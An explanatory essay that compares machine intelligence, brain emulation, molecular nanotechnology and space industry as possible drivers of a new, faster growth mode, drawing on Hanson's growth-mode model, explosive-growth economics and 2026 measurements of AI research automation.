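# Which technology could start the next era of faster economic growth: machine intelligence, brain emulation, molecular nanotechnology or space industry

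## Growth modes and what would count as a driver of a new one

World product is the total value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. Economists have estimated it back to the time before farming, though the estimates become less certain the further back they go. They show that world product grew too slowly among foragers for anyone to notice, faster among farmers, and since the Industrial Revolution fast enough to double more than once in a working life. In the late 1990s, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that this history consists of a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and asked whether another, much faster era could follow. Advocates have suggested four technologies that might start one: machine intelligence designed from scratch, the emulation of human brains, molecular nanotechnology, and industry in space.

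### Three eras and their doubling times

A growth mode is a long period in which world product grows at a roughly constant exponential rate, so its doubling time stays about the same. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000), Hanson looked for these modes in data based on a world product series by the economic historian Brad DeLong. DeLong had estimated output from population, which is a fair guide to output for most of history because people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones that draw on genetic evidence. His final series has 54 data points from two million BC to the present.

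He then tried several curves. The best hyperbola, which describes growth that accelerates without pause, missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. A sum of four exponentials missed by only 1.8%, but one of the four had a 58-year doubling time that matches no obvious era and seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson preferred a version with three exponentials and an adjustable blend between neighbours:

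C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old economy, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how abruptly the second takes over from the first. When a = 1, total output is the sum of the two. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a close to zero spreads it over centuries. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the move to farming and a = 0.094 for the move to industry, so farming displaced hunting, while industry grew alongside farming. The fitted doubling times are about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry.

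The 6.3-year doubling time is much shorter than Hanson's estimate of about 15 years for the observed doubling time of the modern economy. He explains the gap by saying that the industrial transition is still under way. In the fitted model, the new contribution overtakes the old one only in 2020, when the overall growth rate is the simple average of the two underlying rates, giving a doubling time of about 12.5 years. For 2000, the model gives about 14 years. If the model is right, the doubling time will eventually approach 6.3 years.

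Hanson's forecast is based on the next mode speeding up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry, once fully established, would double it about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson also counts an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Hunting grew about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by each of these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks for the next mode. The result depends a good deal on the choice of curve. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced the paper's first version, Hanson put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a figure in days.

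In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson put the doubling time in the next growth mode at a week to a month. The essay combines a current doubling time of 15 years with a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, which would give three weeks to three months. Starting from six years instead would give roughly the shorter range. Hanson expected the change within about a century, but was less confident in the date than in the growth rates. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry takes over moved from 2020 to about 2060.

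### What "faster growth" can mean

Some writers on this subject give growth in per cent per year and others give doubling times, and the two are easy to convert. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. In the other direction, a doubling time of T years multiplies output by 2^(1/T) in one year.

| | Doubling time | Change in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | +0.0003% |
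| Farming | 909 years | +0.08% |
| Growth of 3% a year | 23 years | +3% |
| Industry, as Hanson observed it | 15 years | +4.7% |
| Industry, once complete | 6.3 years | +12% |
| Growth of 30% a year | 2.6 years | +30% |
| Next mode, slow end of the 2008 range | 1 month | ×4,096 |
| Next mode, 2.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks | about ×7 million |

The table includes a 3% row because the world economy grows at roughly that rate. According to a post from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the economy currently doubles every 20 to 30 years, so growth has not yet moved towards the six-year doubling time.

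The 30% row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth" in the recent economic literature. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the term for any growth of world product above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. Such growth would be unprecedented, but it is still far slower than the monthly doubling Hanson has in mind. After one year, the world would be 1.3 times as rich at 30% growth and 4,096 times as rich with monthly doubling. Two people who agree that some technology will bring "much faster growth" can therefore differ by a factor of about three thousand in how rich they expect the world to be a year later.

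Explosive growth means passing a threshold growth rate, while a growth mode is a steady state, so an economy could have either without the other. The completed industrial mode, at 12% a year, would not be explosive. A ten-year construction boom at 30% a year would be explosive, but if growth then dropped back to 3%, the mode would be unchanged, though the world would be almost fourteen times richer. An economy moving to a new mode might pass the threshold and keep accelerating. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, sketches such a path, with world growth at 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Even at 500%, the economy would double only every four and a half months, so growth would still have to accelerate further to reach the new mode.

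Some economists use "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses it in roughly this sense. A simple case from Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) shows the difference. Suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If each machine builds a fixed number of new ones per year, output grows exponentially, perhaps very fast, but at a constant rate. If the machines also get better at building machines, the growth rate keeps rising. Only the constant-rate case is a growth mode in Hanson's sense. An earlier version of the review likewise distinguished a permanent step up in the growth rate, such as the Industrial Revolution brought, from two kinds of "growth explosion", one in which the rate rises for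 ever and one in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The two pictures may be compatible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress in AI capability to end once developers can no longer shorten each turn of the feedback loop. The paper is about AI capability, not world output, but if world output followed the same pattern, accelerating growth could be the transition between one steady growth rate and the next.

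Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, compares Hanson's sequence of modes with the view that growth has accelerated more or less continuously, as larger populations produced more ideas and those ideas supported still larger populations. Karnofsky leans towards continuous acceleration but calls the data ambiguous, and he thinks a dramatic speed-up this century is plausible on either view. Looking for a driver makes most sense on Hanson's view, though, because continuous acceleration has no particular turning point for a technology to have caused.

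### Why electricity and computers do not qualify

A driver is a technology whose spread raises the growth rate of the whole economy and keeps it at the new level. Even a valuable invention can fail this test. If an invention makes the world 10% richer once everyone has adopted it, and the world economy doubles every 15 years, the gain equals about two years of growth. The world reaches each later level of wealth about two years earlier, but its economy still doubles every 15 years.

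Nearly every famous invention fails this test. In the essay that Finney circulated, Hanson lists language, fire, writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines, electricity and radio, and he treats all of them as events within a growth mode. Fire came during the hunting era and printing during the farming era, and each let people produce more without lastingly changing how fast production grew. Economists call electric power a general-purpose technology because many other improvements depend on it. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter of a book about progress, ranks even general-purpose technologies below the handful of changes that reorganize a whole civilization.

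Modern growth has been fairly steady despite major new technologies. Hanson observed in IEEE Spectrum that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with no acceleration attributable to any particular technology. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car and the computer. Jones notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Still, growth might well have slowed without electricity as the easier ideas ran out, and it may take a steady supply of great inventions just to keep growth at 2%.

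Many processes grow much faster than the economy for a while, but Hanson argues that they usually don't speed up overall growth because almost all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, one keeps growing fast until it makes up most of the economy, and total growth then speeds up to match it. He suggests that each mode may also need a minimum scale before it can start. Farming, for instance, may have been impossible until there were enough foragers.

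Hanson (1998) had earlier explained, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, how much a single technology would have to do. Production needs many inputs, among them land, energy, machines, trained people and legal permission, and whichever improves most slowly holds back the rest. A driver would therefore have to raise the productivity of almost all forms of capital (which for him includes skills). He doubted that any one technology could do this quickly. When Finney passed on the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could now expect brain emulation to do what he had thought so unlikely. The essay suggests a possible reply, that human labour goes into nearly everything, so a substitute for it would come closer to meeting the condition than cheap electricity does.

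Nobody is sure what drove past growth modes, which complicates any attempt to predict future drivers from them. Domesticated plants and animals are the natural candidate for farming. For industry, Hanson suggests, "only weakly", the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, which is more a way of organizing people than a technology.

### Millions of loops, a handful of changes

Arguments for a coming driver usually describe a feedback loop, in which more of A produces more of B and vice versa. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained why that is not enough. Denser cities may produce more innovation, which may make taller buildings possible and so make cities denser. Better tutorial videos teach skills, some of which are used to make better tutorial videos. If thousands of factors matter to growth, there are millions of possible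 loops among them. Yet the growth rate has jumped perhaps five times in all of history, including transitions before humans existed. A new mode plausibly begins when a previously blocked loop becomes unblocked and turns out to be strong, but almost none of the loops that become unblocked start a new mode.

Hanson aimed this argument at the "intelligence explosion", the idea that machines able to improve their own intelligence would do so faster and faster. It applies equally to the loop he favours, in which factories make substitutes for workers. He accepts the burden of proof and appeals to standard growth theory, not just to the loop's existence. The size of that burden depends on which loops one counts. Tutorial videos affect only a small part of the economy, and far fewer than millions of loops involve most of what the world spends money on. The small number of past successes is still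 a good reason to ask why each candidate's loop would be strong and what has blocked it so far.

### Four candidates

Machine intelligence designed from scratch is software that does human mental work without copying any particular brain. Today it is mostly trained neural networks. Davidson describes the loop its advocates rely on, in which more ideas raise output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas.

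Brain emulation is a computer model of one person's brain, built from a detailed scan and accurate enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that it was the best chance of reaching human-level machine intelligence within a century, because it requires copying the brain but not understanding the mind.

Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by machines programmed to put molecules in place. Its advocates picture a compact plant, the nanofactory, that could make large products cheaply and also make more nanofactories.

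Space industry is production that uses energy, materials or sites beyond Earth on a scale that matters to world output. It is appealing because an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon approach the limits of what Earth can supply.

These technologies could arrive in sequence. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, foresee AI-directed human labour first, then robot factories that run themselves, then nanotechnology. In a sequence like this, the driver would be the first step that raised the growth rate of the whole economy. Later steps might only extend that growth mode, or they might start another.

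The case for each candidate depends on three things. The first is which cost it would remove and how much of the world's spending goes to that cost. The second is how quickly its equipment could make more equipment like itself, since an economy can't keep doubling every month if its machines take years to produce more machines. The third is whether any part of it, however small, is already growing at the new rate, as we would expect if new modes start as small, fast sectors inside the old economy.

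## The case for machine intelligence designed from scratch

Investment can produce more machines but not more people, and people in rich countries have had fewer children as they have grown richer. Economists who expect AI to bring much faster growth think that this shortage of people holds modern growth down, and that software able to do human work would end the shortage. Machines could take over ordinary jobs, so that the workforce grows as fast as investment allows. They could also take over research, so that technology improves faster. Growth could speed up even if only one of these arguments is right.

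### A workforce that investment can enlarge

Extra equipment adds less when there aren't enough people to use it. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which helps people get more work done until everyone has a good one, after which another adds nothing. If software on the laptop could do its user's job, each new laptop would also add a worker, and the gains from investment wouldn't have to shrink.

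Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, calculated how fast such an economy could grow. Their model leaves out technological progress altogether, so any speed-up comes from the number of workers. Output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here L is the number of workers, human or machine, K is all other capital and A is a fixed level of technology. People save a fraction s of what they produce and invest it in both K and machine workers, which cost c dollars each. Once L and K grow in step, the growth rate is proportional to s and to c^(−0.7), so machine workers at a tenth of the price make the economy grow about five times as fast. With US figures for capital and labour, growth exceeds 30% a year if

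c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c from the price of computing. If the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, software that needed as much computing would have cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. Growth then passes 30% when people save about a fifth of output, as Western countries often have. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Since the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, the higher figure would delay the result by about eight years.

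Robots matter more to the calculation. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of c, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs about $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, c would be $115,000 and the required saving rate would be above 80%. Many jobs need no robot, and robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, but the $15,000 figure covers only a machine worker that does office work.

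With constant costs, this economy settles into a new growth mode, though a slow one by Hanson's standards. For output to double every month at a saving rate of one fifth, machine workers could cost only a little over $100 each, even ignoring the time factories need to build them.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that past increases in the workforce came with more consumers, whereas machine workers would be producing for the same number of people, who might soon run out of things to want without new products. They reply that just bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest would multiply output many times over, with no new technology. This is convincing, but only for a limited time. A hundredfold rise in output would take almost 18 years at 30% annual growth, but less than seven months if output doubled every month, and after that the economy would need new products.

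### How the research loop worked, and how it broke

The other half of the case is new technology. Davidson starts from the long-run record, in which annual growth in world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. To explain this acceleration, he draws on theories in which growth comes from ideas.

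Any number of people can use an idea at once. If one factory adopts a new solar panel design, every other factory can still use it, whereas a machine or a worker can only be in one factory at a time. If a country duplicated all its factories and workers, its output would double without any new ideas. If it also had better ideas, output would more than double.

For most of history, food was scarce and extra output kept more people alive. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth in output therefore increased labour, capital and technology. Doubling all three more than doubled output, so economic growth sped up over time.

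Some evidence for this comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But as Davidson points out, Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the technology ranking.

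Around 1880, birth rates in the richer countries began to fall even though incomes were rising. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Population kept growing for other reasons, so the number of researchers kept rising. Economic growth stopped accelerating, and output per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains this steady 2%, because it supplied the extra researchers that each further improvement required. If so, economic growth should slow this century as population growth slows.

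Machines that could do any human job more cheaply would restore a feedback loop much like the one that existed before 1880. Extra output could again pay for extra researchers, this time by building more machines instead of supporting more children.

The account of the past is the weakest part of this argument. Most papers on very long-run growth explain the acceleration by a single change around the Industrial Revolution, not by a loop that was speeding up all along. David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, fitted a model of the loop to the historical data and found that growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model could easily explain. Growth since 1960 has been slower than in the model, as one would expect if falling birth rates broke the loop. Davidson concludes that the loop probably mattered a great deal but doesn't fully explain the acceleration. Even if growth accelerated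 continuously in the past, his account gives a new technology a definite role, because something would have to repair the loop before growth could accelerate again.

### When growth accelerates instead of settling

Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and it isn't obvious that a research loop can outrun this. Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition under which it can. Suppose machines do all the work, so that K now includes machine workers as well as other equipment, and write

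Y = A × K^β

(growth rate of A) ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is the amount spent on research. The exponent φ measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds progress up. If I grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing λ/φ times as fast. Each doubling of research therefore multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ), while each doubling of equipment multiplies output by 2^β. When both double, output rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ + β), and growth accelerates if

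λ/φ + β > 1

If the value is above 1, output more than doubles each time the inputs double. This leaves proportionally more to invest in the next round, and that round comes sooner. If the value is below 1, each round adds proportionally less, and growth falls back to the rate that population growth or some other outside force can sustain.

The best available estimate of λ/φ for the US economy, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about 0.32, so doubling productivity takes roughly nine times as much research. If copying every factory and machine worker doubles output, β is 1 and β + λ/φ is 1.32. Doubling the inputs then multiplies output by 2.5, and growth would accelerate as long as β stayed above 0.68. In today's economy, investment can't produce more workers, and capital alone has an exponent of about 0.3, so the sum is at most 0.62. AI would raise β by letting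 investment add more researchers and other workers, so growth could accelerate even if machine researchers were no more inventive than human ones and λ/φ stayed as low as it is now.

Davidson thinks falling birth rates explain the end of the acceleration in growth better than research becoming much harder in the twentieth century, though he remains uncertain. In several growth models, he found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with research as hard as it has been, and that the fall in birth rates would have stopped the acceleration even if research had been much easier.

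A burst of automation could also bring explosive growth without a new growth mode. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, machines cheaply take over 90% of tasks while the remaining 10% limit output. With middling assumptions about how much those tasks matter, output rises a hundredfold and then stops rising. If the rise took less than about 18 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on this argument less than on the others, partly because nobody knows how long the automation would take.

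Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen and find none decisive. They think regulation, for example, is unlikely to prevent it. England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machines, but people smuggled both out from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually gave up. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's 2021 estimate was above 10%, which he reached by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published Davidson's report and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

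Economists in the main survey Davidson found were far more sceptical. All thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. Recent modelling, including the 2026 papers by Ord and by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, looks more closely at the narrower loop in which AI improves AI.

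### What the machines would have to do

Both mechanisms need machines that can replace people in nearly all work. If machines take over a fixed list of jobs and then stop, growth rises for a while and falls back, as it does in a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that Davidson discusses. To keep growth high, machines must keep taking over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year, or take over all of them. Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up the automation of production, research and the deployment of new technology. Tasks that improve slowly can also limit growth.

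Software could do the mental work first. But researchers also run physical experiments, and a growing workforce needs factories, power stations and mines, so robots would have to follow. The software and robots must also cost less than the people they replace. Even perfect software would have lacked enough computing power in 2023, when Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US workforce.

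### How far it has come in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Before this update, METR's chart showed task lengths doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer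 and more open-ended tasks, and METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be skewed if the people who tried the harder tasks were also more skilled, because their times would understate how hard those tasks are for people in general. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five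 hours.

AI companies also measure how well their agents do on real research work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI found in November that its agents finished, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That is close to half, so their time horizon on this work was roughly two to four hours. But the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

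Such work looks harder for AI than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's data for the same models. The METR-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from the method, because Naam estimated the METR lengths from scores on a general index of AI capability. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. Employers need work that is right most of the time, so the 80% figures are more relevant to replacing workers than the usual 50% ones.

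Judgement is another weak point that matters for the research loop. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on coding and mathematics by having a computer check the answers, but nobody can check so quickly whether a research direction was a good choice.

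AI already does much of the work of AI research, however. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and graded them from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains. Claude did the grading, so the rise since February may be more informative than the 26% itself.

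OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from growing as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

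The most direct evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate also covers only AI progress at one company. For the whole economy to grow faster, ideas in medicine, energy, construction and everything else would have to come faster too.

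Other work is further from automation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Cost is also uncertain. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than the $15,000 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for a whole machine worker. But one researcher can direct many agents at once, so this spending is weak evidence of the price of a given amount of work.

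All these measurements concern work at a computer, not whether robots can do physical work such as laying bricks or repairing a pump. Davidson and Hadshar expect people to do physical work under AI direction at first. During that stage, better instructions could make each worker more productive, but investment still couldn't increase the number of workers.

### Thorstad's objection to self-improving intelligence

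In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts that machines can keep improving their own general intelligence, faster and faster, for long enough to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as advocates expect. He grants that AI may reach something like human intelligence, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

He argues that advocates of such an extraordinary claim need strong evidence, and that research usually yields less for the same effort over time, which counts against the claim. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but the progress made per unit of research effort fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level by 2014. Self-improving AI would face the same problem,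 because easy discoveries run out for human and machine researchers alike. It would also need more energy, materials and factories, and a shortage of any one could slow the process.

Thorstad also questions whether faster computers bring proportional gains in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

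Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how much can depend on one assumption. Bostrom defines the speed of improvement as the design effort put into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises with the AI's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets much faster growth, with infinite intelligence after 18 months, by assuming that improvement becomes easier as intelligence rises. He bases this on the steady doubling of computer power, which he supposes came from a constant research effort. The effort actually grew enormously, so Thorstad concludes that improvement was getting harder.

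The best reply is that the economic case doesn't need Bostrom's assumption. Thorstad notes that Davidson's models already include diminishing returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition does too, and growth still accelerates because the number of machine researchers rises with output. Their workforce calculation doesn't require any further invention. Thorstad also explicitly leaves aside the weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. His points about energy, materials and factories do apply to the economic case, though, and estimates of research returns can't settle them.

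Thorstad challenged advocates to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The evidence available in 2026 meets that challenge only in part. METR's time horizons keep doubling, but Fithian explains that METR's original method assumes a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need to do it. On that scale, regular doubling is linear progress in difficulty, much like a steadily rising chess rating. The length of the task may be the better measure for economic growth, since employers pay for people's time.

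METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns so far, according to Mowshowitz. Thorstad could reply that fast progress at one moment doesn't show that it will last through many rounds of improvement, which is how he answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed to Alan Turing's early success in designing computers. But Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may do little harm to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know. Software that does most human jobs may be that close. A monthly doubling of world output is much further off, since in Erdil and Besiroglu's model it requires machine workers about a hundred times cheaper than those that give 30% growth.

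## The case for brain emulation

Designed software does some kinds of human work much better than others, and in Hong's tests it still fell short of what an employer expects. Brain emulation would avoid this unevenness by copying something that can already do whole jobs. An accurate enough computer model of a lawyer's brain could do the lawyer's work, even if nobody understood how the brain does it. Hanson expects such a machine to start a new growth mode because it could replace people in almost every kind of work at about the same time.

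### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson (1994) compared emulation, which he called uploading, to moving a program to a new kind of computer in *If Uploads Come First*. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can translate the program without knowing how it works. In a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of the smallest working parts, such as nerve cells (neurons) and the synapses that carry signals between them. Engineers would have to know how each kind of part responds to signals, but not how billions of them together produce, for example, a legal argument.

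The first step is to scan a brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, but Hanson thought some people would volunteer anyway.

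Researchers also need equations for how each type of neuron and synapse turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. They fit these equations to recordings of neurons in living brains. They then assign an equation to every neuron in the diagram, link the equations as the neurons were linked, and run the model on many chips at once. The model also needs a body, real or simulated, since Hanson expected a mind without senses to go mad. He thought crude eyes and fingers would be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics.

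The main technical uncertainty is how much detail the model needs. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains that emulation is feasible only if the brain has "scale separation", meaning that there is some scale below which the details stop mattering. Computers have this property. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its stored bits and its logic, and can ignore the exact electric currents because small differences in them don't affect the result. Turbulent fluids lack it, since the smallest eddies can change the largest ones and a model can't leave them out.

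Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail for brain emulation, from large mental modules down to quantum effects. Most of the experts at a workshop they held in 2007 thought that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6, and a scan fine enough to show details five nanometres across. The table gives their estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at these levels, running at normal speed.

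| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Hardware per worker at 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | $15 million |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each small part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | $150 billion |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling and other chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ | $150 trillion |

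The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 for 10¹⁵ operations a second. In their model, $15,000 is also about the most a machine worker could cost if growth is to be explosive at a normal saving rate. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years after 2023, hardware for level 4 would fall to $15,000 around 2048, and hardware for level 5 around 2081. Hanson based a 1994 example on 10¹⁵ operations a second, a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

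These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and better algorithms or special-purpose chips could greatly reduce them. Sandberg and Bostrom also think the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because engineers could use a working emulation to learn what detail they can leave out. Even so, the level of detail needed could determine whether an emulation is an affordable worker or only a scientific achievement.

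### Why so many jobs could go at once

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictured all work as a landscape beside a rising sea. The height of the ground shows how much better people are than machines at each task, with elite hairdressing among the hills. Machines do the tasks under water, and the sea rises as machines get better or cheaper. Each rise takes work from some people but makes other people's work more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, cut the pay of saddle makers and raised that of machinists and car designers. Machines have been taking over tasks for centuries without causing a jump in growth.

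Hanson expects a jump in growth if automation reaches a point where a small further advance would let machines take over a huge number of jobs. Emulations would create this situation because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so once an emulation was cheaper than a person in one job, it would be cheaper in most others too. Designed software has a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, so it would take over one group of jobs at a time.

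How suddenly emulations would flood the labor market depends on which part of the technology is ready last. Some people earn ten times as much as others, so if emulations gradually got cheaper, they would replace the best-paid workers first. If computer prices kept falling at the same pace, a tenfold drop would take about eight years. But if hardware were already cheap when researchers got the scans and neuron models right, the first working emulation could undercut nearly everyone immediately. Hanson assumed this order in 1994, and in 2008 he still guessed that the neuron models would take longest.

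Copying would make the change even faster. Hanson suggested that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A copy would also know everything the original had learned, so an employer could train one worker thoroughly and copy it as often as needed.

Few people would have to agree to be copied for copying to spread. In his 1994 article, Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who is willing to be copied. The copy borrows the money for its own hardware and repays the loan from its wages. Another copy is worth making as long as contract lawyers earn more than it needs to live on and repay its loan. One willing lawyer could therefore push down wages across the profession until they barely covered a copy's costs, and many of the world's contract lawyers would be copies of her.

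The 2008 essay gives three reasons why an economy with such workers would grow much faster:

- Factories can make a computer far more quickly than parents and schools can raise and educate a worker. Hanson thought that this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. When most workers are computers, the cost of making workers falls at that faster rate too.
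- A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them. Since technologies improve faster when more people use and study them, computers would improve faster than before.

Hanson's expected growth rate depends heavily on the last two. If output doubles every 15 years, quadrupling the growth rate cuts the doubling time to a little under four years, still about 45 times as long as a month. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, each halving of the cost of a machine worker makes the economy grow about 60% faster. Growth would therefore keep accelerating until computers stopped getting cheaper, and then settle into a steady mode.

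None of the three reasons depends on scanning brains. Hanson's growth forecast requires only computers that can do most important mental work as well as people can, and designed software of that quality would have the same effect as emulations. He points out that the forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people, or on how quickly they become intelligent. Emulation adds the plateau, which is a reason to expect one technology to reach all these jobs together.

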